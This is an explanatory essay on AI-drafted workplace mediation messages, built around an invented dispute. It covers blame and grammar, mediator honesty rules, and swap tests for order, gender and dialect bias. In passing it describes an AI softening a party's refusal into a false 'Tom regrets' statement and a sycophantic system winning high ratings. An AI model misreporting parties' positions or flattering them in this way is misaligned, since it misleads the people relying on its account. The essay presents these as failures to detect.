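| Why Tom sent it | Does not know | The client had asked twice for an update | Reported by Tom |
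| What happened afterwards | The client has stopped writing to her | Did not know this | Reported by Priya |

The list deliberately leaves out the words "late" and "blamed" and does not treat silence as agreement. Priya cannot confirm that the client asked twice, so this remains Tom's report until somebody checks the client's emails. If Tom finds a message from Monday in which he asked for the figures by noon, it belongs on the list even though it helps him, because a fair list does not need the same number of points in each person's favour.

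The manager should first check with each colleague that nothing on the list came from a remark they wanted to keep private. Both colleagues should then see the list and correct it before anyone drafts a message. Each can change the record of their own account and mark where they disagree with the other's, but neither can delete what the other reported. Bergen and Kraus warn that AI summaries may misrepresent a party's interests, and that party is usually best placed to notice. If an early version said that Priya sent the figures "six hours late", she could change this to "six hours after Tom expected them", which Tom can accept without giving up his claim about noon. Tom might replace "Tom complained to the client" with "Tom answered the client's question".

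The manager should then open a new conversation and give the system only the corrected list. Leaving out the two original accounts removes most of the personal style that can sway a model, though the list is itself a retelling and its wording can still favour someone. Listing the points in chronological order avoids putting either person's grievance first, and swapping the names in the finished draft is a useful check.

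For a quarrel over one email, this should take each colleague perhaps 15 minutes. If Priya has not answered by the deadline, the manager should ask her why before drafting anything. She may be busy or may not want to take part, and a message based only on Tom's answers would again leave out her side.

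## Can a message avoid assigning blame?

Once the AI system has a corrected list of facts from both colleagues, it can start drafting the manager's message. Even if every fact in the message is right, Priya or Tom may still think the manager blames them. That impression will come partly from the wording, which the manager can change, and partly from how people judge each other's conduct, which is harder to control.

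### What blame consists of

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish blame, which judges a person ("Priya should have sent the figures sooner"), from judgements of an event ("It's a pity the client had to wait").

In one model, people assign blame in steps. They notice that something broke a norm and decide that a person caused it. Then they ask whether the person did it on purpose. If so, the amount of blame depends on the person's reasons. If not, it depends on whether the person was obliged and able to prevent what happened.

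Under this model, blame depends on different questions for the two complaints in the invented dispute. Tom wrote his email on purpose, so blame for him depends on his reasons, such as the client's two requests for an update. Priya presumably did not mean to keep anyone waiting, so blame for her depends on whether she had an obligation to send the figures by noon and whether she could have. Almost every item on the list of facts bears on one of these questions, so no selection of relevant facts is neutral in its effects. For example, readers will probably blame Tom less if the message mentions the client's requests and more if it leaves them out.

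Expressing blame also requires what Malle and colleagues call warrant. People can call an act "just wrong" without explaining why, but they cannot reasonably say that someone deserves blame and refuse to give grounds. The person blamed can then dispute those grounds. Malle and colleagues cite research in which people contested, at least in part, 95% of the complaints made directly to them. A manager who blames Tom in the message can therefore expect him to defend the email before discussing anything else.

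Blame is also a stage in the development of a dispute. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, call the stages naming, blaming and claiming. Their example is a shipyard worker who installs insulation. Naming happens when he stops taking his breathing trouble for granted and sees it as an injury. Blaming happens when he holds his employer or the manufacturer responsible. Claiming happens when he asks for a remedy, and a refusal turns the claim into a dispute.

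Priya has named an injury (the client no longer writes to her) and probably blames Tom's email for it. She may not yet have asked him for anything. Felstiner and colleagues stress that these stages are unstable, because people revise their views of who is at fault as they hear new information and go through a dispute process. The manager's message is part of that process, so it could strengthen Priya's grievance or persuade her to drop it, even if the manager intends neither.

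### Stating, implying and leaving readers to infer

"Tom was wrong to name Priya to the client" states blame. "Tom saw fit to name Priya to the client" implies it, because "saw fit" suggests he should have known better. "Tom wrote to the client that 'we are waiting for Priya'" only reports what he did, but a reader who thinks colleagues should not name each other to clients will still infer that he is to blame.

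A rough way to tell implied blame from inferred blame is to reword the message accurately, keeping the relevant facts. If no such rewording removes the blame, readers are inferring it from the facts. Otherwise, the original wording implied it.

Tom's own email implied blame by naming Priya, even if he did not mean to blame her. It contains no accusing word, and it was presumably true when he sent it. But the client had asked for an update and did not need her name, so Tom could have written "we are still waiting for some of the figures."

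Implied blame is harder to answer than stated blame. If the manager writes that Tom was wrong, Tom can ask why and give his reasons, but if the manager writes that Tom "unfortunately" named Priya, Tom will sense the criticism without having a clear claim to answer. A manager who has decided that someone did something wrong should therefore say so openly and give reasons.

### How grammar affects blame

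*How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010) reports the best-known experiments on grammar and blame. In the first, 236 Stanford students read about Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In one version she "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", while in the other "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". The students rated how much she was to blame and decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay.

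In the second experiment, 179 students also learned how much an independent panel had blamed Mrs Smith. The third, with 589 online participants, used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. In one version of the account, he "tore part of the bodice", and in the other, "part of the bodice tore".

| Measure | Person as subject | Object as subject |
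|---|---|---|
| Blame for Mrs Smith, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Payment by Mrs Smith | $935 | $689 |
| Payment by Mrs Smith, with the panel's rating | $731 | $578 |
| Timberlake's share of the blame | 38.8% | 30.5% |

In the Super Bowl experiment, the wording made a similar difference among participants who watched a video of the incident. This makes it less likely that the wording of the restaurant story mattered only because readers pictured different accidents.

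Wording has a real but limited effect. Even when the account said the candle toppled by itself, the students put Mrs Smith at the middle of the blame scale and made her pay almost half the damage. Other people's stated blame mattered much more. Payments averaged $426 when the panel had given her a low blame rating and $974 when it had given her a high one, more than three times the difference between the two wordings. A manager who chooses verbs carefully but adds that "HR was not impressed with Tom" will probably undo the benefit.

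The participants were also judging strangers. Priya and Tom know what they did, so changing the verb may affect them less than it affects an HR officer who reads the message months later.

*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant experiments and confirmed the results in English. In Croatian, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and no detectable effect on payment. If an employer's staff work in several languages, a careful English draft may therefore not work the same way in translation. Grammar is only one of several influences. In *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, a conference study by Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), the race of the person who caused the accident also affected students' judgements.

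Blame can also influence grammar. In an experiment in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and then described it. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use verbs that identified a person as the one who acted. A manager who privately blames Tom may therefore type "Tom told the client about Priya" without noticing that the wording reflects that blame, and the AI system will start from that sentence.

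Advice about this often concentrates on the passive voice, which is too narrow. "The client was emailed by Tom" is passive but still names him. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) lists four structures that can obscure who was responsible, taken from research on news reports of police killings. Applied to Tom's email, they would be:

- a passive ("The client was emailed by Tom")
- leaving out the person who acted ("The client was emailed")
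- turning the act into a noun ("the client email incident")
- a verb that needs nobody to act on anything ("An email went out")

*Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on descriptions of police killings that leave out who did the killing. Participants who read such descriptions were less likely to hold police officers morally responsible or to demand penalties, especially when the person killed had been unarmed. A police killing is a much graver subject than an office email, but the mechanism should be similar, because it is hard for readers to blame someone the sentence leaves out.

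### Other ways to imply blame

"Priya missed the deadline" presupposes that there was a deadline. So do the denial, "Priya didn't miss the deadline", and the question "Why did Priya miss the deadline?" Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. It does particular harm when people dispute whether there was a deadline, because Priya cannot answer the question without conceding that there was. "Late", "delay" and "forgot" carry the same assumption, and "again" implies an earlier offence.

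A writer can also cast doubt on one side only. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models write about international conflicts, treats uneven hedging as a form of bias and contrasts "may constitute violations" with "constitutes war crimes". An office equivalent is "Tom asked for the figures by noon, but Priya feels that he didn't", which presents Tom's memory as fact and Priya's as a feeling. Using "remembers" for both would fix this. "Feels" should be used only for actual feelings, such as embarrassment.

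*Poli-Bias* also covers unequal detail, such as giving mitigating factors for only one party. If the message has three sentences on the pressure Tom was under and one on when Priya sent the figures, readers will find him easier to forgive. The message doesn't have to give them equal space, but both should have had the chance to give their reasons.

Order is harder to get right, because something has to come second and, as in Cobb and Rifkin's recordings, it can sound like a reply. Even a writer who tells events in chronological order has to choose where to begin. A message that begins with Tom's request for the figures is about a deadline, while one that begins with the email is about Tom's conduct.

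The same goes for requests. If the manager writes "Priya, please confirm deadlines in writing" and then "Tom, please leave names out of client emails", the first request seems to address the main problem. Asking them both the same question avoids ranking their faults.

### Blame in text written by AI

An AI system can follow the usual advice about grammar and still hide who did what. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) compared news articles with stories and summaries that language models wrote from them. The stories contained fewer passives than the articles, but they left out the person responsible six times as often as the summaries did. In one story about an assault, every clause was active and had a subject, but the subject was "the conversation", not the attacker. Checking individual claims against the article found no contradictions. The distortions mostly made the perpetrator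 seem less responsible.

The gap appeared for neutral events as well as serious ones, and the study attributes it to the freedom the task gave the models. A request for "something warm that helps them move on" may give the model similar freedom, even though a message to two colleagues is not a story. Asking it to report the listed facts in order and name who did each thing would probably be safer.

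Short factual summaries can also be slanted. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that several models slanted news summaries more often than human writers did. In one example, the human writer reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. In the model's version, a "growing scandal" had hit the country. A model could similarly call Tom's email an "incident".

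Giving the model no side to support does not guarantee balance either. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), models summarised court cases from the viewpoint of a participant, such as a defence lawyer, or with no assigned role. The summaries with no role often included more content favouring the defendant in criminal cases, or the plaintiff in private ones, than those written from a participant's viewpoint. One possible explanation in the study is that summaries with no role may align with the party seeking relief or defending against charges. If so, a workplace draft might lean towards whoever complained first.

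The parties' names may matter as well. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) varied the parties' gender in 11,270 conflicts from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum. Only a minority of the four models' verdicts changed, but the changes consistently favoured women, so a model might judge Tom's email more harshly because it affected Priya.

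### Three drafts to Priya and Tom

Suppose the manager had skipped the questions to both colleagues and given the AI system only Tom's email and a line about Priya's reaction. The first draft (invented, like the others) might read:

> Hi both, the figures for the client were late on Thursday, so Tom had to explain the delay. Priya feels that his email singled her out. Priya, please make sure you meet deadlines in future. Tom, it may be worth keeping names out of client emails where possible.

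It is polite and mentions both complaints, but nearly every phrase favours Tom.

| Wording | What it implies | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| "were late" | There was a noon deadline | "Priya sent the figures at 6 p.m." |
| "so Tom had to explain the delay" | Priya caused the email and Tom had no choice | "Tom wrote to the client that 'we are waiting for Priya'" |
| "Priya feels that his email singled her out" | Her complaint may be only a feeling | "Priya says the client has stopped writing to her" |
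| "make sure you meet deadlines in future" | Priya has failed to do so and is the main problem | Remove |
| "it may be worth ... where possible" | Tom did nothing seriously wrong | Remove |

The manager notices that the draft is hard on Priya and asks the system for something that does not blame anyone. The second draft goes to the other extreme:

> Hi both, there was a misunderstanding between you about some figures on Thursday, and an email went to the client that caused some upset. Communication could have been better on both sides. I'd like you both to apologise and put this behind you.

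"Misunderstanding" still settles the disputed point, only differently. If Tom never mentioned noon, Priya misunderstood nothing, and if he said it clearly, calling it a misunderstanding excuses her. "You remember the request differently" is accurate in both cases. "An email went to the client" omits the sender, so the revision must name Tom. "Caused some upset" does not say who was upset, and it describes Priya's practical problem with a client as a feeling.

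The last two sentences are the worst. The first draft mostly implied blame, while this one comes close to stating it, in equal shares, for two people whose conduct the manager has not yet assessed. The manager should delete both sentences. After these changes, the third draft reads:

> Priya and Tom, you remember the request for Thursday's figures differently. Priya remembers Tom asking for them "on Thursday", and Tom remembers asking for them "by noon on Thursday". Before the figures arrived, Tom wrote to the client, "we are waiting for Priya". Priya sent the figures at 6 p.m. Tom says the client had asked him twice for an update. Priya says the client has stopped writing to her since his email. I have not decided who is right about the timing. What would each of you like to happen now?

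"Since his email" still implies that the email caused the client's silence, which nobody has checked. The client may have been on holiday. If Priya blames the email, the message could say "Priya thinks this is because of the email" to make clear that the link is her opinion. Otherwise the manager should end the sentence after "writing to her".

The draft also includes a reason for Tom's email but none for the timing of Priya's figures. Before sending it, the manager should ask Priya whether she wants to add one. She may have been waiting for data from another team, for instance, and Tom may not know that.

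The remaining message is a short account of the agreed facts and the disputed one, a concern from each person and a question. It is rather dry and will not satisfy anyone who hoped for the manager's support. Tom may still read the quotation from his email as an accusation, and Priya may read "6 p.m." the same way. But the message has to include the quotation so that Tom knows what Priya was objecting to, and the time so that she knows what he was waiting for.

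### When a message without blame hides a wrong

A manager trying to be fair can easily miss the danger in the second draft. Coates and Wade (2007), in *Language and Violence*, argue that people often describe one-sided acts as if both people had taken part. They and their colleagues had found court judgments and news articles that described verbal abuse as "a disagreement", and a physical assault in which the victim fought back as "exchanging blows". Coates and Wade say this mutual language implies that the victim is at least partly to blame and conceals that one person was responsible.

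They analysed only five accounts in detail, from a perpetrator, a psychiatrist, a judge, a government minister and a therapist, so the article does not show how common the pattern is. Their subject is violence, and Tom's email is plainly not an assault. But they list workplace harassment among the subjects where misrepresentation is common, and a manager may not know at first whether one email is part of something worse.

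Their argument also works best when it is already clear who did what. Some conflicts are mutual, and describing them in terms of a victim and a perpetrator would also be false. Priya and Tom remember a conversation differently, so "you disagree about the timing" describes them both correctly. But only Tom wrote to the client, so "the problem with the client between you" would be wrong. The manager can check who did each thing and use "you both" only for what they both did.

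A message that says "you both" can blame an innocent person. If Tom never mentioned noon, "you could both have communicated better" criticises Priya for not knowing something nobody told her. Language models may be prone to this kind of compromise. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, when rewording a story brought the models into agreement, they most often agreed that everyone was at fault.

Saying nothing about fault can also clear someone who did wrong. If Tom had been blaming Priya in front of clients for months and the message mentioned only "some confusion over timing," the next manager to read the file would think two colleagues had resolved a small misunderstanding.

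Coates and Wade go further and say that no account of violence is impartial, but they also say that some accounts are more accurate than others. For the manager describing an office quarrel, accuracy is therefore a more realistic aim than impartiality. The third draft will influence how readers judge Tom, as would any alternative, but it is more accurate than the second.

Mediators can reply that deciding who did wrong is another institution's job. Felstiner and colleagues observe that some processes, such as counselling, may drain a dispute of its moral content and spread responsibility, while litigation may focus blame. A party who wants a verdict can go to a court, a tribunal or an HR investigation. A mediator who gave verdicts would lose the trust of whoever came off worse, and could then no longer help. In advice that draws on the same article, Riverdale Mediation wants family mediators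 to remain "curious, neutral and non-judging".

This is a good reply where the other institution exists and the parties know how to reach it. It is weaker in the invented dispute because the manager is that institution, at least at first. A manager who declines to judge in the message and then never investigates has in effect decided that nothing happened. The third draft includes the statement "I have not decided", which is honest only if the manager is prepared to decide if necessary. Priya also needs to know that she can still make a formal complaint.

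A message that spreads responsibility around has a drawback even when a formal route exists. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that too few wrongs become disputes, and such a message might persuade Priya that she has no real grievance against Tom. That would be good if her suspicion of him was mistaken and bad if it was correct, and the manager may not know which.

The duty not to judge also applies only to the mediator. Malle and colleagues describe how blame can repair a relationship when the person wronged calmly explains which shared expectation the other broke, and the other can respond with a reason or an apology. If the AI system removed all blame from what Priya says to Tom, her message would give him nothing to apologise for.

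### Softening a message without misreporting it

Mediators often soften the messages they pass between parties, which can turn into deception. The American Bar Association's *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (Formal Opinion 518, 2025) sets limits for lawyers who act as mediators. They may not make statements they know to be false. They may pass on a party's statement, even an exaggerated one, if they make clear that it is the party's and not their own opinion. If they know the statement is false, they may not suggest that they believe it. They must also avoid any "inappropriate gloss" when they describe one party's position to the other.

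These limits are stricter than those on a client's own lawyer, who may exaggerate in negotiations how unwilling the client is to compromise. The American Bar Association's ethics committee reasons that people expect this from an opponent and discount it, but have no reason to be on guard with a neutral mediator. In a 2006 footnote, the committee had said that the rule against dishonesty should not hold lawyers to a higher standard of truthfulness as mediators than as representatives.

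The opinion does not bind managers or software companies. JAMS's *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation* points out that even for lawyers it is persuasive guidance, not law. But in the American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications*, Norman Feit recommends it to anyone who offers mediation. The reasoning about trust applies at least as well to an AI system that an employer presents as neutral.

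Suppose Tom tells the manager, "I'm not apologising. She was late and the client needed to know why." The system could report this to Priya in several ways.

- "Tom regrets how the email came across." This is false.
- "Tom would like to focus on the future." This may be true, but it hides his refusal from Priya, who might wait for an apology that is not coming.
- "Tom does not want to apologise. He says the figures were late and the client needed to know why." This drops the anger and keeps everything else.

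The third version contains the word "late", which the manager had to remove from the first draft, but the word now clearly reports Tom's claim about a disputed point instead of making it the manager's own. The manager does not have to pass on Tom's refusal, and must not do so without his permission if he said it in confidence. But if Priya asks whether Tom is willing to apologise, the manager should say "I can't share what he told me" and not invent something hopeful. Feit gives mediators the same advice about confidential information.

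Softening a message can also be unfair to the person who sent it. If Priya says that Tom humiliated her in front of a client, and the mediator tells Tom that she "had some concerns about the email", he may think a brief acknowledgement is enough. The mediator could instead write "Priya says she felt humiliated in front of the client", which leaves out the accusation about Tom's intentions but still shows how serious the complaint is.

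Waldman (2026), in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, reads the ban on gloss as a warning against "strategic reframing", which means rewording a position to make it more persuasive. This need not rule out all rewording. When Stulberg's mediator turned the complaint about a "young hoodlum" into a proposal about stereo hours, he removed the insult without changing the hours. Adding that the neighbour was keen to be friends would have been gloss.

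Waldman also discusses mediators who hide where a proposal came from. If one side has an idea but fears looking weak by offering it, the mediator might tell the other side that "an idea emerged". Nobody is named in this wording either, and Waldman thinks mediators now need to consider more carefully whether such answers amount to white lies. In the office, "it has been suggested that we write to the client again" would hide whether the idea came from Priya, Tom or the AI system. Tom might accept the idea from the manager but resent it from Priya, which is a reason for the manager to say whose idea it was or openly state that this is confidential.

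Feit recommends "looping", in which the mediator checks a message with its author before passing it on. Showing Tom the summary of his words, like the earlier list of facts, would catch versions that are unfair to him but might miss ones that flatter him, since he might happily approve "Tom regrets how the email came across". So someone should also compare the summary with what he said.

### What wording can remove

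The manager can remove every judgement that the message states or implies, including disputed assumptions, one-sided doubts and apologies that nobody has agreed they owe. Removing these doesn't make the message less accurate, and usually makes it more so. Fausey and Boroditsky's experiments suggest that changing the grammar alone would reduce blame modestly, but a false assumption about the deadline could do more harm than any choice of verb.

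The message will not change what Priya and Tom already believe about each other, or remove blame that rests on agreed facts. The manager could reduce that blame only by leaving out facts that one of them needs, which would favour the other.

The wording also has to change if new facts emerge. Suppose Tom finds the message in which he made the request. The manager can no longer write that the two "remember the request differently" as if the answer were unknown. An accurate draft would say, "Tom's message on Monday asked for the figures by noon on Thursday. Priya sent them at 6 p.m." This uses no accusing words, but almost every reader will conclude that she was late. Readers still could not tell whether she was to blame, because she may never have seen the message or may have been unable to finish by noon. The manager should ask her about both before sending anything.

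## Checking whether the mediation was impartial

The manager now has a draft that, on a careful reading, seems to blame neither Priya nor Tom. But the manager helped write it and may overlook a slant that one of them would notice. Mediators' codes require impartiality in conduct, attitude and appearance, so no single measurement can establish it, and a mediator can pass one check and fail another. An assessor can observe what the mediator does, ask the parties, compare outcomes across many disputes or, if the mediator is software, swap the parties and run the same dispute again.

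### Observing the mediator's conduct

Gerami (2009) wrote in *Bridging the Theory-and-Practice Gap* that there was little objective evidence on whether mediators are partial. Unlike judges, who work in public and follow rules of procedure, mediators work informally and leave no public record. Gerami also described how mediators can make one party's view seem more legitimate without arguing for it, by choosing who speaks first, holding private sessions or rewording what people say.

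An AI system that works in text leaves a full record, which makes its conduct much easier to check. Observers agree on what to measure, such as the number of speaking turns, challenges and expressions of sympathy, and the length of summaries, then measure each for each party. Two people should do this separately, with the parties' names hidden, because they may disagree about whether "How do you know he didn't mention noon?" is a challenge or a request for information.

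Suppose two observers check the system's separate chats with Priya and Tom and agree on these invented counts:

| What the observers counted | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 4 | 4 |
| Follow-up questions that challenged the account | 3 | 1 |
| Expressions of sympathy | 0 | 2 |
| Words in the system's summary | 60 | 130 |

The mediator asked Priya and Tom four questions each, but most of Priya's challenged her, while Tom got sympathy and a longer summary. Counting only the questions would miss these differences. Garcia and colleagues found similar differences in the session in which Doreen accused the mediator of siding with Sheila.

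Unequal counts justify a closer look but don't prove favouritism. Priya may have given vaguer answers, or Tom may have written more. The observers should check whether the system would have challenged Tom for an equally vague answer.

Equal counts can also hide a problem, because observers count what the mediator said and can miss what it left out, such as the right to make a formal complaint.

### Asking the parties

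Perceived impartiality (whether the parties believe the mediator treated them alike) is worth measuring in its own right because people who distrust a mediator may stop telling it things. In *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session*, Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard (2019) surveyed the parties and mediators in 35 real sessions at community mediation centres. They asked whether mediators treated the parties equally (symmetry) and whether mediators explained what they were doing or about to do (transparency).

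The parties overwhelmingly rated their mediators as neutral, and the mediators rated themselves as even more neutral. Parties who saw more symmetry or transparency also tended to see more neutrality, and symmetry seemed to matter more. Symmetry and neutrality were associated with satisfaction, but transparency was not.

These are correlations between answers from the same people, and someone who liked the mediator may have rated everything highly. Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard also warn that the sample was small and perhaps unrepresentative, because people who felt badly treated may have been less willing to take part.

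Their most interesting result for an AI mediator is that neither speaking order nor talk time correlated significantly with perceived symmetry. Order may matter less than Cobb and Rifkin's recordings suggest, or it may matter without the parties noticing, in which case no survey of the parties would reveal it.

A low rating from the party who did worse is weak evidence of bias. People on opposite sides of an issue often each think the same news report favours the other side, and parties may react to a mediator the same way. If Priya rates the message two out of seven and Tom rates it six, the message may favour Tom, or Priya may have hoped the manager would take her side. High ratings from both are also weak evidence of impartiality, since a sycophantic system could get them.

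Ratings are more informative when the assessor can compare people who did equally badly. If women who got little of what they wanted rate a mediator much lower than men who got equally little, disappointment alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A manager with only two people to ask should put a specific question to them, such as "Does this message report what you told me correctly?", before anyone knows how the dispute will end.

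### Comparing outcomes

A mediator could be polite to everyone and get good ratings while the settlements consistently favour one group. The MetroCourt project looked for this pattern in small-claims cases in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1990 and 1991. The original report, *MetroCourt Project Final Report* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993), found that minority claimants received less money than other claimants and minority respondents paid more, especially in mediation.

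LaFree and Rack (1996), in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*, then examined how much of this was due to differences between the cases. They used 312 cases decided by a judge and 154 settled in mediation, usually with two volunteer mediators. For each case, they calculated the money awarded or agreed on as a share of the money claimed. "Anglo" in the study means non-Hispanic white, and most of the minority claimants were Hispanic.

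| Claimant | Average share of the claim, in court | Average share of the claim, in mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Anglo women | 60.1% | 68.9% |
| Minority men | 55.3% | 39.8% |
| Minority women | 65.3% | 45.8% |

These averages compare unlike cases. A business collecting an unpaid bill tends to recover more of its claim than someone suing a neighbour over damage, and minority claimants brought fewer collection cases and had lawyers less often. LaFree and Rack adjusted for differences such as case type, claim size and the presence of lawyers using regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant.

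After allowing for the other differences, the ethnic and gender differences in court were no longer significant. In mediation, a comparison based only on the parties' ethnicity and gender showed minority men receiving 38 cents less than Anglo men for every dollar claimed. Allowing for the other differences reduced the gap to 20 cents, which was still significant. For minority women, the gap fell from 31 cents to 15, which was no longer significant. Anglo women did not do worse than Anglo men in mediation, and may have done slightly better when someone was claiming money from them.

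The remaining gap could be due to bias or to something the researchers did not measure, such as the strength of each claimant's evidence. Comparing cases by the mediators' ethnicity gives some evidence about which it was. When at least one mediator was Anglo, Anglo claimants received about 35 percentage points more of their claims than minority claimants did. When both mediators came from minorities, the gap was 11 points and not statistically significant. But only 16 minority claimants had two minority mediators, and the gap was smaller partly because Anglo claimants received less.

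The project's interviews and questionnaires suggested how this might happen. In one case, a Hispanic man sought compensation from his Anglo neighbours for vandalism, and they had admitted most of the damage. The two Anglo mediators called him "rigid and authoritarian" and focused on helping the neighbours clarify what they wanted. LaFree and Rack think Anglo mediators treated minority claimants' demands for money as more negotiable. But they also found that respondents conceded less to minority claimants, which mediators cannot fully control.

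Some people also wanted things other than money. The researchers had to leave out 94 mediations that ended without agreement and 32 in which the parties settled for something else, such as repairs. Minority claimants accepted such settlements about twice as often as Anglo claimants (26.1% against 12.5%) and were more satisfied with them than with money. One of them, the owner of a jewellery business, was "not happy" with her settlement and had felt uncomfortable confronting the man who damaged her goods, yet reported being "very satisfied" with the outcome. Her rating and the money would suggest opposite conclusions about whether the mediation went well for her.

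A company that sells an AI mediator could make similar comparisons across thousands of disputes. For workplace cases, it would have to record outcomes such as who apologised, whose duties changed and who left the team, and compare only similar disputes. Priya and Tom's manager cannot use this method. If Priya ends up apologising, the message may have pushed her into it, or she may have missed a deadline she knew about.

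### Swapping the parties

Unlike a human mediator, an AI system can handle the same dispute twice without remembering the first time, as long as each run starts in a new conversation. This makes the swap test possible, in which the tester exchanges the parties' names, order or roles and checks whether the mediation shifts in anyone's favour.

Suppose a company tests its system on 20 invented disputes. For each one, the system writes two drafts in separate conversations, with the two parties' accounts given in opposite orders. A reviewer who does not know which order produced which draft decides which is kinder to one party, chosen beforehand. In 16 disputes, the kinder draft is the one written when that party was listed first, so those disputes count as favouring the party listed first. The other four count as favouring the party listed second.

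If order made no difference, each dispute would be like the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses can come out in 1,048,576 ways (2 multiplied by itself 20 times). Of these, 4,845 contain exactly 16 heads, 1,140 contain 17, 190 contain 18, 20 contain 19 and one contains 20. A split this uneven in favour of the second party would have been just as suspicious, so the total is doubled:

> probability = 2 × (4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.012

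A system with no order effect would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about once in 85 tests. This is good evidence of an order effect, but the 1-in-85 figure is not the probability that the system is unbiased. The calculation leaves out any disputes in which the reviewer sees no difference, but the company should still report them because they show that order often does not matter.

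A test of this size can easily miss a smaller effect. A split of 14 to six has a p-value of about 0.115, which most researchers would not count as evidence of bias. Even if a system favoured the first party in 70% of disputes in the long run, a test with 20 disputes would give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 only about 42% of the time.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a real test of this kind, in which models judged pairs of answers to 29 questions. GPT-4o mini preferred the answer it saw first on 21 questions (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1 mini did so on 17, which was not a statistically significant preference (p = 0.458). But when each question was analyzed separately, position significantly affected GPT-4.1 mini's choices on 24 of the 29. It favored the first answer on some questions and the second on others, so these preferences partly cancelled out in the total.

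A tester should record both how often the result changes and which side benefits. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured both in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 20 set-ups in which models acted as judges. The models judged 15 legal cases that had divided real appeal judges, and other models wrote the arguments for each side. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Three set-ups significantly favoured whichever party came first, and five significantly favoured whichever came second.

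The least stable set-up, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, changed its decision in 58% of trials when the order of the arguments was swapped, yet it chose the party presented first 51% of the time. On average it favoured neither position, but the result for a particular party depended largely on whose argument came first. These were close cases that required a winner, so a mediator's drafts might change less. Some decisions would also change without a swap, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Running each order several times shows how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

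A system that passes a swap test is consistent, but consistency is only part of fairness. Suppose a tester swaps Priya's and Tom's names throughout, so that Tom sends the figures and Priya writes to the client. If the system calls the figures "late" in both versions, it has treated the two names alike but has still accepted a disputed deadline. A system would also pass if it told both people to apologise in every dispute, or if it summarised both accounts badly.

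Some differences between the runs are legitimate. If Tom is Priya's manager and the tester reverses their ranks, a good draft may have to change because the facts have changed. The tester should decide beforehand which differences would count as favouritism.

### Gender, ethnicity, dialect and fluency

Researchers have used swaps to look for demographic bias, mostly in verdicts, advice and ratings rather than in mediators' messages. When Sharma and colleagues swapped genders, 5% to 19% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured women. Because the changes went in both directions, the net shift was only about two to five percentage points.

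The gender of the person affected mattered more than the gender of the person being judged. In one conflict, a man refused to move near his partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the rent and debt. Three of the four models blamed him when the partner was a woman, but none did when the partner was a man.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, compared how ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, replied to men and women who had clearly behaved badly. They used 1,298 accounts, each with a male and a female narrator version. In conflicts outside intimate relationships, such as bullying or stealing credit at work, the replies put full blame on men about six percentage points more often than on women. The share of text correcting or accusing the narrator was also about nine points higher for men. The gaps were larger in intimate relationships,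 at 23 and 14 points, but in those accounts the partner's gender changed along with the narrator's.

These results do not show that models favour women in every task. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labelling an author's gender or ethnicity had no systematic effect on how models judged explanations and creative writing. Age labels did affect their judgements, but the models almost never mentioned these labels when explaining them. Asking a system whether a party's identity influenced its draft is therefore not a useful check.

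Dialect may be a bigger problem than names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on yes-or-no questions about short texts. When a text contained a name associated with Black people, 18 of the models called the person aggressive more often, but the average difference was about one percentage point. When the same content was in African American Vernacular English instead of standard American English, the models called it professional 77 percentage points less often and found anger in it 15 points more often.

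The dialect test used only 35 pairs of texts and one American dialect, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. But all 19 models showed the effect for both professionalism and anger. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research with a similar pattern, in which models spoke well of African Americans when race was explicit but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested it.

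The usual swap test misses this effect if the tester exchanges only the names, because each account keeps its writer's dialect. In Törnberg's study, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more employable than people with white names, yet they rated writers of the dialect as less employable. An employer that tested only names could conclude that the system was fair, or even that it favoured minorities. To test for dialect bias, the tester has to rewrite an account in another dialect without changing its meaning.

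People who write less fluent English may also get worse help. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested 34 open models with 190,911 requests for help with writing that differed in fluency but not in meaning. A one-point rise in fluency on a four-point scale was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in reply quality on a five-point scale. The difference is small, and it was measured on writing requests, not disputes. Word choice and how people organised their requests mattered more than surface mistakes, so spellchecking a party's account would probably not remove the disadvantage.

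In a dispute between colleagues from different countries, the system may misread their emotions as well as their writing. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* warns that models may interpret emotions from an overly Western perspective.

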